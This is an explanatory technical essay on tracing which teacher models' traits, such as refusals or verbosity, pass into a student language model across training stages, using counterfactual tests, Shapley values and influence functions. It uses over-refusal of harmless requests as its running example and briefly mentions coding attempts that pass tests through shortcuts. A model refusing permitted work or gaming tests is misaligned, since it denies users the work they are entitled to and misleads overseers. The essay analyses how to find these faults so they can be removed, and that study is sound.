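# Tracing which teacher model's dispositions survive in a student trained through several synthetic-data stages

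## How several teacher models shape one student

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it in stages, each with its own data and objective, and much of that data is now synthetic, meaning that other language models wrote it. A teacher is a model whose outputs, rankings or scores are used to train another model, called the student. Along with skills, a student can pick up traits from its teachers, such as values it favours, requests it refuses, habits of style and errors it keeps making. Most students have several teachers, often different ones at each stage. Tracing a trait means finding out which teacher it came from and at which stage the student acquired it.

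*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The institute released the training data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), which are most of what someone would need to follow this process in one case. Many developers release at most the finished model.

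### The stages in order

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The smaller Olmo 3 trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, code and scientific papers. Other models indirectly influenced even this stage. The Olmo 3 team sorted web pages into 24 topics so it could use some more heavily, and it did the sorting with a small classifier trained on topic labels from Llama, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Some developers also add large amounts of synthetic text to pretraining. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 250-billion-parameter model from the Korean company Upstage, describes a mixture of 10 trillion tokens with four parts real text to six parts synthetic.

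Midtraining is a late part of pretraining that uses a smaller, more concentrated mixture of data, 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3. The sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic make up roughly 57 billion of those tokens, although 5 billion come from the Flan collection, which consists of benchmark questions put into templates, not text written by a model. The mixture includes instructions with answers and long passages of worked reasoning, so the student learns from assistant models before it is trained to be an assistant. The team included this material because it improved benchmark results. In a comparison at equal length, a mixture with such material averaged 50.7 on the base-model benchmarks, and a mixture without it averaged 48.8.

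Another short stage extended the length of text the model could handle. OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, an earlier model from the institute, wrote exercises that the team inserted into scientific papers. Two thirds of the tokens in this stage came from the midtraining mixture, so the model trained again on text from the midtraining teachers. This stage produced the base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant.

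Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to reproduce example answers to prompts. The team assembled about 2.3 million examples for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, generated most of the answers in mathematics, code and precise instruction-following. DeepSeek R1 generated the answers to chat and safety prompts.

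Preference optimisation trains the model to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using the model's own earlier probabilities as the reference point. For Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The contrast between the answers mattered more than the quality of the chosen ones. More SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered a 7-billion-parameter development checkpoint's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on pairs of strong and weak answers raised it to 72.9. At this stage, the student therefore learns from the difference between the two teachers rather than simply copying the one that wrote the chosen answers, so training should do little to strengthen or weaken a trait that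 both teachers have.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the student writes the answers itself. It produces a group of rollouts (complete answers, including the written reasoning) to one prompt, something scores each rollout, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Programs score mathematics, code and instruction-following for Olmo 3; for open-ended chat, Qwen3 32B acts as judge and gives a score between 0 and 1. The training signal for a rollout is its advantage:

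advantage = its own reward − the mean reward of its group

If a judge raises every answer's score by the same amount, subtracting the mean cancels the increase, so it doesn't affect the student. The judge influences the student only through its preferences among answers the student already produces.

These stages can branch. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without visible reasoning, has its own SFT, DPO and RL stages, but its SFT starts from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think. The team found that this raised its average score by 3.3 points. It also makes QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 indirect teachers of Olmo 3 Instruct, which nobody would learn from its own fine-tuning data.

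### What a teacher can do

The most obvious way for a teacher model to shape a student is to write answers, whose wording, reasoning and refusals the student learns to reproduce. A teacher can also write prompts, which determine what the student practises on but not how it responds. Sometimes one model does both. To train Olmo 3 Instruct to use software tools, its developers had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 write about 200,000 complete interactions, including the user's requests, the tools' replies and the assistant's messages.

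In preference optimisation, a teacher supplies either the chosen or the rejected answer in a pair. The model that writes the rejected answers shapes the student by showing it what to avoid, and developers may check its answers less closely. The Olmo team, for example, filtered the chosen answers but deliberately left the rejected ones unfiltered, reasoning that an incorrect answer could make a useful contrast.

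A model that only judges answers can still pass on a habit to the student. Ettinger and colleagues observed that model judges tend to prefer longer answers, and students often become long-winded by training on the resulting pairs. Large models also write longer answers than small ones, so pairs like the Qwen3 ones have the same bias even without a judge. To reduce this bias in chat and multi-turn conversations, the team kept only pairs whose two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

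Filtering determines which examples the student sees. A filter can be a program, a model or both. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the KwaiKAT Team, describes a filter that scores each attempt at a programming task for qualities such as exploration, verification and honesty. It removes or down-weights attempts that passed their tests through shortcuts. Filters can also keep a teacher's traits from reaching the student. The Olmo team removed SFT answers that mentioned other model developers and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, both of which plausibly came from the models that wrote the data.

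In the remaining role, the teacher supplies token-by-token probabilities for text the student has written. The next part explains this role, which Olmo 3's recipe does not use. The table lists the main models that Ettinger and colleagues name at each stage.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Who wrote the text | Who sorted, filtered or scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly natural text from the web | A classifier trained on labels from Llama, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |
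| Midtraining | Qwen3, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o4-mini; existing reasoning traces from QwQ, Gemini and others | Programs that check answers; quality classifiers |
| Long-context extension | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B; midtraining data again | A filter on how far text compresses |
| Think, SFT | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 | Programs, including code tests by GPT-4.1 |
| Think, DPO | Qwen3 32B (chosen), Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | No judge: the larger model's answer always wins |
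| Think, RL | The student; GPT-4.1 rewrote some prompts | Qwen3 32B for chat; programs for the rest |
| Instruct, SFT | GPT-4.1; GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 for tool use | GPT-5 for web-search questions; programs |
| Instruct, DPO | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B; GPT-4o and GPT-3.5; a pool of other models | GPT-4.1 for the pool's answers |
| Instruct, RL | The student | Qwen3 32B for chat; programs for the rest |

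Some teacher models appear at several stages in the table. Qwen3 models rewrote mathematical web pages for midtraining, wrote both the chosen and rejected responses in the preference pairs, and judged chat answers in RL. A trait traced to Qwen3 could therefore have come from at least three stages, each of which would need a different change.

### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Several technical reports from 2026 describe another arrangement, in which the developer first trains a set of specialist models, each strong in one area, and then merges their abilities into a single student. Distillation means training a student to match a teacher's outputs, and it is "on-policy" when the student writes the training text.

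*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* gives a full account of the method. Upstage trained twelve specialists through SFT and then RL in their own domains. Three cover reasoning (mathematics, science and engineering, code) and five cover work with tools, from coding to search. The other four cover instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention, that is, declining to answer when the model does not know. Each training prompt goes to exactly one of the twelve. The student writes a rollout, and the specialist then computes, at every position in that rollout, how probable it finds each of the 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary as the next one. Training pulls the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. The quantity to minimise at each position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution S lies from the teacher's distribution T, with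 the sum running over all tokens v:

Σ S(v) · log( S(v) / T(v) )

The measure is asymmetric. At a position with only two possible continuations, the divergence is about 1.61 if the teacher gives one of them 99 per cent and the student splits evenly, but about 0.64 if the roles are reversed. The penalty is therefore large when the student does what the teacher would almost never do, and much smaller when it drops one of two things the teacher does equally often. One would expect a specialist's firm habits to carry over more reliably than its occasional ones.

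Upstage used the student's own rollouts because a student trained only on its teachers' text never learns what to do after its own mistakes, which put it in positions that none of the training examples cover. With on-policy distillation, the teacher responds to the positions the student actually reaches. Upstage also left out any reward for correct final answers, because each specialist had already gone through RL and its probabilities should reflect what it learned from the rewards. This gives the student less room to overtake its teachers, which Upstage accepted because it wanted the student to match them.

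The method's routing makes a trait easier to trace if the developer keeps the routing table, because each prompt has a single responsible teacher. But tracing is also harder because the student writes all the text, so a search through the rollouts for a teacher's phrases would find only the student's. The teacher contributes probabilities, which a training run can compute, use and discard.

Models differ in how many teachers they have and how those teachers are divided. *Motif 3* (2026), on a 314-billion-parameter model from Motif Technologies, describes seven teachers. The company trained six with RL and one, for software engineering, with SFT. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* lists five experts, in software engineering, tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge. These are likewise merged using the student's own trajectories.

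Specialists have teachers of their own. One of the Motif specialists learned when to abstain by training on scores from a model judge, which gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial one, 0.333 for no attempt and 0 for an incorrect one. If the finished Motif 3 admits ignorance readily, or too readily, that scale may be the cause, even though it is two steps back from the student. Motif Technologies also trained a preliminary SFT model, used its failures to decide what further data to generate, and then started again from the pretrained checkpoint. The preliminary model therefore influenced the final model's training data but passed on no weights.

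Specialists of this kind usually share a starting model with their student. All seven Motif teachers started from the same general SFT checkpoint as the student, and Upstage's twelve appear to branch from one generalist in the same way. When a developer buys or collects data from other companies' models, the teacher and student don't share a starting model. QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, for example, were not trained from Olmo 3's base model. A trait can sometimes pass to the student through data that has no visible connection to it, and a shared starting model makes this much more likely.

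### Why an auditor asks

Suppose an auditor finds that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think refuses harmless requests. This behavior could have come from several sources. Midtraining included the instruction data of Tülu 3, an earlier project of the institute. DeepSeek R1 answered some 86,000 safety prompts for SFT, the two Qwen3 models answered about 12,000 more for the preference pairs, and Qwen3 32B judged chat answers in RL. The fix depends on which source is responsible. For example, replacing the SFT answers would not correct a judge that rewards caution.

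Published benchmark results alone are not enough to determine which teacher's dispositions survived. This model's safety score was 64.8 after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after RL. The largest gain came when the team extended RL from 750 to 2,300 steps, which raised the score to 83.6 even though the list of RL prompts has no safety category. This model's training is also unusually well documented. Upstage, for example, does not report the composition of its SFT data or its first round of RL data.

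A lasting repair has to correct the data, judge or specialist that introduced the refusals. An auditor could instead recommend more training to suppress them without finding their source. That may work for the current model, but the unchanged source can cause the same fault in the next student.

The entry point may also be a dataset that someone else made. Ettinger and colleagues, the Olmo team, searched their midtraining data for benchmark questions, which inflate test scores if a model has trained on them. They found and removed many from ready-made datasets such as Flan and NVIDIA's Nemotron, which in some cases contained complete test or validation sets. According to *Motif 3*, Nemotron releases also supplied about 70 per cent of that model's 12.5 trillion pretraining tokens and most of its SFT data. The two developers took different selections, and Motif Technologies did some filtering,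 so a particular fault may not have reached both models. But the Olmo team's cleaning protects only those who train on its copy, while a correction to the Nemotron release would reach every developer who downloads it afterwards.

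## What it means for a trait to come from one stage

A student doesn't always pick up its teacher's faults, and a trait they share may have come from somewhere else. In one experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a student learned by on-policy distillation from a teacher that heavy SFT had damaged. The student scored 0.430 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the teacher scored 0.364. Likeness to a teacher is therefore weak evidence of where a trait came from, and it is more useful to ask what the student would have been like without that teacher.

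This is an old idea about causes. The philosopher David Lewis, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out, held that a cause makes "a difference from what would have happened without it". Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, apply the idea to training stages. For a trait, their definition becomes:

contribution of stage S = trait rate of the finished student − trait rate of a finished student that skipped S

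To produce the second student, Zhang and colleagues start the later stages from the checkpoint before the skipped stage. They also reset the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser state from earlier updates. A stage can be all of SFT or only the steps that used one teacher's answers, and its contribution depends on which definition is used.

Skipping a stage can change the data in later stages. If the Olmo team skipped SFT, the preference pairs from the Qwen3 models would stay the same, but the student would write different rollouts in RL. A stage's contribution includes these indirect effects, so both rates have to be measured on finished models.

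Tracing effects from one stage to the next can lead us to attribute a trait to the wrong stage. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if no boulder had fallen. Similarly, a student might learn rudeness from its SFT teacher, then become polite because an RL judge penalises that rudeness. The politeness does not come from the SFT teacher if the student would have been just as polite without that teacher.

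### Skipping, deleting and replacing

"Without the stage" can mean skipping the whole stage, deleting the suspect examples and retraining on the rest (a removal test), or keeping the prompts and retraining on another teacher's answers (a replacement test).

In an invented case, teacher A writes all the SFT answers for a student that ends up refusing 30 per cent of harmless requests. One in twenty of the SFT prompts concerns safety. If the developer skips SFT, the rate is 1 per cent, so the stage contributes 29 points. If the developer deletes only the safety prompts, the rate is 27 per cent, just 3 points lower. If teacher C, which rarely refuses, answers the safety prompts instead, the rate is 8 per cent, 22 points lower.

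All three results can be correct. Without SFT, the student hardly acts as an assistant, so it will rarely refuse requests as an assistant would. Deleting the safety prompts leaves it with no examples of how to handle such requests, so it may fall back on the milder caution in A's other answers. Training on C's answers instead teaches it a different behaviour. Google DeepMind found this pattern for two traits in Gemini models trained on Olmo 3 prompts, where replacing the answers removed the traits and deleting the prompts hardly changed them.

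However, a replacement test compares teacher A with teacher C, not with having no teacher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel case, in which Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill if she would otherwise have left empty-handed, but not if she would otherwise have bought the same cake. If C refuses as often as A does, replacing A's answers with C's will leave the student's refusal rate near 30 per cent, even if A's answers taught the student to refuse. Trying several replacement teachers makes it less likely that a researcher will wrongly conclude that the trait did not come from A.

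The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer considering a filter needs the removal test, and one choosing a teacher for the next model needs the replacement test.

### When two teachers have the same trait

Suppose now that teacher B, which also refuses too much, supplies the data for a later stage. The numbers in the table are again invented. In a run "without" a teacher, a neutral teacher that lacks the trait supplies the data instead. The two columns describe different students.

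| | Either teacher is enough | Both teachers are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Trait rate with neither A nor B | 4% | 4% |
| Trait rate with A alone | 30% | 4% |
| Trait rate with B alone | 32% | 4% |
| Trait rate with both | 34% | 34% |
| Fall on removing A | 2 points | 30 points |
| Fall on removing B | 4 points | 30 points |
| Fall on removing both | 30 points | 30 points |
| Shapley value of A | 14 points | 15 points |
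| Shapley value of B | 16 points | 15 points |

When either teacher alone is enough to produce the trait, an auditor who removes one at a time will see the trait's rate fall by 2 and 4 points and may conclude that neither teacher matters much. Removing both lowers the rate by 30 points. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election won 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, so changing one vote at a time reveals no cause. Mueller warns that experiments on the internal components of neural networks systematically miss duplicate causes for the same reason.

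When the trait requires both teachers, removing one at a time overstates their combined effect. Each removal lowers the trait's rate by 30 points, and the two drops add up to 60, although the rate is only 30 points above where it started.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the 30 points into shares that add up to the total. Each teacher's share is the average amount by which adding it raises the rate, across all possible orders of adding the teachers. In the left-hand column, A adds 26 points if it comes first (from 4 to 30 per cent) and 2 if it comes second (from 32 to 34), so its share is 14. B adds 28 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is 16. The orders are used only for averaging, since A trains the student before B in every run.

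For k teachers, let v(S) be the trait rate when the teachers in the set S do their own work and neutral ones replace the rest. The Shapley value of teacher i is:

φ(i) = (1/k) · Σ [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ] / C(k − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of teachers in S, and C(k − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size.

In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) proposed using this measure, the Shapley value, for training data. They showed that, apart from a constant factor, it is the only measure that meets three conditions: a source that never changes the result gets zero, two interchangeable sources get the same value, and if a score is the sum of two others, each source's value for that score is the sum of its values for the other two. When they searched for mislabelled examples, Shapley values found the errors soonest, while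 removing one example at a time worked about as badly as random inspection on two of three models.

The method can also assign values to whole data sources, such as the 22 health centres whose patient records Ghorbani and Zou used to predict disease. One centre had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. A teacher could likewise have a negative value for a trait that its data suppresses. A teacher's Shapley value depends on the training method, the measure and the rest of the data, so A's 14 points would change if the developer chose a different B.

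Shapley values alone are also a poor guide to removing the trait. Values of 14 and 16 are close to 15 and 15, but the first student needs both teachers replaced with neutral ones and the second needs only one replaced. Chockler and Halpern's "degree of responsibility" distinguishes these cases. It equals 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the cause in question. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the trait counts as present above a rate of 20 per cent, A's responsibility is 1/2 where either teacher is enough and 1 where both are necessary. It is simplest to report all four rates along with any shares.

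Even the four rates cannot show whether both teachers contributed to the trait or only one did, with the other as a backup. Philosophers call the second case preemption, and their usual example is two assassins who take aim, the second of whom holds fire on seeing the first shoot. Suppose that B is an RL judge that favours refusals, and that A's data has already made the student refuse a certain kind of request every time. Every rollout in a group then earns the same reward, so each advantage is zero and the judge's rewards don't change the student. Without A's data, the student would refuse only sometimes, and the judge's rewards would train it to refuse more often. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that tests that remove one cause at a time fail under preemption, just as they do under overdetermination. Reward logs from the original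 run could show whether both teachers contributed.

Google DeepMind found that Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the production versions on safety tests. SFT was evidently enough to produce those scores, but RL might have produced similar ones after a different SFT stage.

### How much of a trait is left

Later training can weaken a trait that A introduced. Retention is the share that is left, measured against a control student that never trained on A's data but went through the same later stages:

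retention = (trait rate after − control rate after) / (trait rate before − control rate before)

Here "before" and "after" refer to the later training. Suppose that, in the left-hand column of the table, the student refuses 56 per cent of harmless requests just after A's stage and the control refuses 4 per cent, a gap of 52 points. If the later teacher is neutral, they finish at 30 and 4 per cent, so retention is 26/52, or 50 per cent. If the later teacher is B, they finish at 34 and 32 per cent, so retention is 2/52, or about 4 per cent.

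The student with the lower retention refuses slightly more often. A's data no longer makes a difference because B taught the control to refuse too. Low retention can mean that the student lost the trait or that the control acquired it too, and only the underlying rates distinguish the two cases.

Some researchers use the word for a simpler ratio. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* divides the later score by the earlier one. By that measure, SFT that lowered an MMLU score from 0.436 to 0.364 left about 83 per cent of it. But each MMLU question has four options, so guessing would score about 0.25, and only 61 per cent of the score above that level was left.

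### Four histories with the same ending

A stage may have taught the student a trait, or elicited one that the student had learned earlier but rarely showed. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, make this distinction for abilities. They ask whether the model could have produced a behaviour before the stage within a realistic budget of samples and search. Asking only whether the behaviour was possible is not useful, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability.

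A sudden jump in a trait is not proof that the stage taught it. RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength called β. For two competing answers, Li and Liu show that the best trade-off between reward and penalty satisfies:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

Suppose that a student refuses a certain request 0.2 per cent of the time, that refusing earns one point more than answering, and that β is 0.1. Training then raises the odds of refusal about 22,000-fold, so the student refuses about 98 per cent of the time. A few answers sampled from the earlier checkpoint would probably include no refusals, but a thousand would have an 86 per cent chance of including at least one. Sampling the earlier checkpoint many times is therefore a practical way to tell elicitation from teaching.

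Another approach is to measure how much information the student had to absorb. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, record how well the student predicts each training answer just before learning from it, then add up how much worse those predictions are than the finished student's predictions on new examples. Eliciting an ability the student already has takes far fewer bits than teaching a new one, even when the starting test scores are identical. When the researchers taught a skill such as multiplication in advance, the information thresholds for the later task fell 10- to 100-fold, because the later training then only had to elicit the ability. So far the method covers only SFT, and the experiments test abilities such as arithmetic, not values or refusals.

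Replacing the teacher at the earlier stage can show whether the later stage taught the trait or only elicited it. If the later stage taught the trait, the student should still acquire it. If the later stage only elicited it, the trait should disappear, as in the right-hand column of the table. Skipping the later stage can't distinguish these cases, because the trait disappears in both.

A stage can also release a trait that earlier training had suppressed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that further fine-tuning made models substantially more harmful in every case, including when the dataset was Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning on Dolly probably weakened the models' safety training rather than teaching them to do harm. Under the definition, the whole contribution still belongs to the final stage, because a student that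 skipped it would lack the trait. To recognise a release, an investigator can check whether the trait was already present in a checkpoint from before the suppression. A replacement test on the final stage should also leave the trait in place, because that stage's teacher was not its source.

In the remaining history, two teachers reinforced the same trait. Removing either one then changes little, and removing both changes a great deal.

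### What the runs cost

Comparing every subset of k teachers takes 2^k training runs. That is four runs for two teachers, but 4,096 for the twelve specialists behind Solar Open 2. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) offer faster approximations for this reason in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. Ghorbani and Zou add sources in random orders and stop once adding more makes little difference. A rougher method is to remove each teacher alone and then all of them together, which takes k + 2 runs including the original, or 14 for twelve teachers. This can show that some teachers duplicate each other, but not which ones.

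Each comparison also needs repeats, because training depends on random choices such as the order of the data. A number called the seed fixes those choices. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that one small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models that reason in Greek, estimates that detecting a 6.3-point difference would take about 11 seeds for each version of the training, and a 3.2-point difference about 40. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. With the same noise, detecting the 2-point fall from removing A would take about 100 runs of each version, while detecting the 30-point fall from removing both would take only a few. Some traits vary much less between seeds than others. Across three seeds, the Greek models always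 reasoned in Greek, but the share of answers that lacked the required final line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent.

Training runs with smaller proxy models take less compute, but their results may not hold for the full model. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 pretraining datasets with a 125-million-parameter model and again with a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter one. At a standard learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each training update), the two rankings disagreed severely. In a separate comparison of two datasets, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which was better. Training the small model with a much lower learning rate raised the correlation between the rankings above 0.95. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives more support to using proxies and finds that data influences models consistently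 across scale. However, Wang and colleagues ranked the datasets by how well the models predicted text, and a trait that depends on advanced skills may not appear in a small model.

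## Influence functions across several training stages

The comparisons described so far need at least one new training run, and most need many. Training data attribution tries to predict their results without new runs by estimating how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Its best-known tool is the influence function, a formula that statisticians developed in the 1970s and researchers first applied to neural networks in 2017. It estimates only how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Tracing a behaviour to a teacher takes several more steps, and each adds its own errors.

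### One example and one query

Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over N examples as small as possible, where the loss L measures how badly the model predicts an example. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, derive the influence function from this starting point. At the best parameters the average loss has no slope in any direction, because otherwise a small step would lower it further. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

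average loss + (ε/N) · L(z)

The extra term has a slope at the old minimum, equal to (ε/N)·g, where g is the gradient of the loss on z (its slope with respect to each parameter). The parameters therefore shift by a small amount Δ, until the slope of the average loss cancels the new one. The distance depends on how quickly the slope of the average loss grows, which a matrix H, the Hessian, records. The new minimum satisfies H·Δ + (ε/N)·g = 0, so

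Δ = −(ε/N) · H⁻¹g

It remains to work out what the shift does to a query, such as the loss on a particular refusal. If q is the gradient of the query's loss, that loss changes by q·Δ. Setting ε to −1 brings the example's weight down to zero, which gives

change in query loss on removing z = (1/N) · q · H⁻¹g

The Hessian describes how tightly the data constrain the parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter and 1,000 training examples, and let g be 2 and q be 6. If the curvature is 4, removing the example raises the query loss by 6 × 2 / (4 × 1,000), or 0.003. If the curvature is only 0.4, the data constrain the parameter less and the loss rises by 0.03. With many parameters, the Hessian also describes how changing one parameter affects the slope in another. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, which is far too large to store or invert.

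Most work on language models therefore uses an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in detail in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*. It ignores interactions between weight matrices, so each matrix gets its own block of the Hessian. It rebuilds each block from two much smaller tables, one of how the layer's inputs vary together and one of how the gradients at its outputs vary together. This is inaccurate because inputs and gradients aren't independent, so EK-FAC keeps the main directions from the two tables but measures the curvature along each direction again. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 280 trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores about 50 million numbers. Users also add a small constant, called damping, to every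 curvature, because dividing by a curvature near zero would produce enormous scores.

Bao and colleagues checked the EK-FAC approximation on a small language model with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers they analysed. They ranked 500 training examples for each of ten queries and compared the rankings with those from a slow iterative solution of the same formula. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.61 for EK-FAC and 0.22 for a plain product of gradients that leaves out the Hessian. EK-FAC took under 4 seconds per query after about 70 minutes of preparation, while the iterative solution took 15 minutes per query. This test does not show whether the formula predicts what retraining would do.

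### What a later stage leaves of an earlier one

The ordinary influence function formula does not distinguish between training stages. An investigator can pool the midtraining and SFT data and apply the formula to the finished student, but this assumes that the student minimizes the loss on the pooled data. Bae and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the student has partly forgotten the earlier data.

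Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, gave the first derivation for two stages. They started from a puzzle: if the later stage had only one minimum, training would reach it from any starting point, and the earlier data would have no influence at all. Neural networks have many minima, and fine-tuning usually ends in one near its starting point. Chen and colleagues represent this with a penalty for moving away from the earlier checkpoint θ₁. The later stage then minimises

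later loss + (α/2) · (distance from θ₁)²

where α is the strength of the pull back to the start. Suppose that removing an early example shifts θ₁ by δ. At the new end point, the later data's resistance to the shift has to balance the pull towards the moved start. If H₂ is the Hessian of the later loss and I is the identity matrix, the end point shifts by

Δ = α · (H₂ + αI)⁻¹ δ

With one parameter and later-stage curvature h, this becomes a simple survival factor:

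share of the earlier shift that remains = α / (h + α)

If the curvature is 3 and the pull is 1, a quarter of the shift remains after one stage. Each further stage multiplies what is left by its own factor, so three such stages leave 1/64 of the original shift. The table shows other cases with a pull of 1.

| Curvature of the later loss | Left after one stage | Left after three stages |
|---|---|---|
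| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.0001% |

Where the later loss is flat, the later data are indifferent to the parameter and the earlier teacher's effect persists in full. Where it curves steeply, the later data nearly determine the parameter and little remains. On this account a midtraining teacher's habit should outlast SFT, DPO and RL if none of their data bears on it, however long ago the student learned it. A real student has billions of parameters, and the steep directions differ from stage to stage, so the factors become matrices. Putting the pieces together, the effect of removing an example from the earlier stage is

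change in query loss = (1/N) · q · α(H₂ + αI)⁻¹ · H₁⁻¹g

Here q comes from the finished student, and g and H₁ come from the earlier checkpoint. Bao and colleagues extended the method to large language models using EK-FAC. Their printed formula leaves out the factor α at the front. The omission doesn't affect the ranking of examples from one stage, because α scales all their scores equally, but it distorts comparisons between teachers from different stages. With α at 0.0001, the highest value their experiments allow, the earlier teacher's scores would be 10,000 times too large.

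A deeper problem with α is that ordinary fine-tuning contains no such pull. The penalty stands in for training stopping near where it began, and its strength cannot be determined from a training log. At a curvature of 3, reducing α from 1 to 0.1 cuts the surviving share from 25 to 3 per cent. The method is therefore better suited to ranking examples within an early stage than to estimating how much of an early teacher's influence remains.

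Chen and colleagues tested their scores by removing examples and repeating both training stages. They used small image classifiers, one of which first learned to tell birds from frogs and then learned the other eight categories in CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning left the shared layers fixed, the correlation between predicted and true changes in loss was 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Replacing the Hessians with identity matrices reduced the MNIST correlation to 0.17. When fine-tuning updated all the layers on CIFAR-10, as SFT of a language model usually does, the correlation was 0.40, so the scores accounted for only about 16 per cent of the variation.

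Deleting the 10 per cent of pretraining images scored as most harmful raised accuracy after fine-tuning only from 58.15 to 58.36 per cent, while deleting a random 10 per cent lowered it to 58.08. Tripling the number of fine-tuning examples and steps reduced the average size of the pretraining images' influence from 0.22 to 0.15, which supports the general picture that the influence of early training data weakens with further training but survives it.

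Bao and colleagues first checked that fine-tuning keeps a model's weights close to their starting values. In two pairs of base and fine-tuned models, with 560 million and about 3 billion parameters, the weights had moved by no more than 8 per cent of their original length. This supports the assumption that the weights stay close, but doesn't show that the later stage had reached a minimum. They then asked the smaller fine-tuned model factual questions, such as where someone was born, and measured how highly the influence scores ranked sentences stating the answer. The two-stage influence function did better than the ordinary one when damping was small, and about as well when damping was larger. Even the best results were, in their words, "far from perfect retrieval".

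Finding a sentence that states a fact is also different from finding the text that caused an answer. In a case study, Bao and colleagues asked the larger model where fortune cookies originated, and it wrongly answered China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article explains that fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that a similar cookie came from Kyoto. The article is clearly relevant, but it is hard to see how it caused the error. The search procedure favours relevant documents because it scores only those similar in meaning to the query. If a trait reached the student through data with no visible connection to it, that data would never be scored.

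### Following the training run

Both versions of the formula assume that each stage ends at a minimum of a fixed loss, but later stages often do not. The safety score of Olmo 3 Think, for example, rose sharply when its developers extended RL, so the model had not reached a minimum before then. In DPO, the SFT checkpoint is both the starting point and the reference model in the loss, so removing an SFT example changes that loss. In RL, removing an SFT example changes the rollouts on which the student trains.

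An alternative is to follow the path that training actually took, an approach called unrolling. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that such methods do not depend on convergence. Each update moves a parameter by the learning rate η times the slope. If an earlier change has shifted the parameter by δ, the slope there differs by hδ, and after the update the shift is (1 − ηh)δ. After K updates it is close to

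exp(−ηKh) · δ

This is another survival factor, but it replaces the unknown pull α with the learning rate η and the number of steps K, which developers record. With a curvature of 3, a quarter of the shift remains when ηK is 0.46, and 1/64 remains after three times as many steps. Tripling the fine-tuning in the CIFAR-10 experiment reduced influence much less, as one would expect if a large part of that influence lay in directions where the later loss was flat.

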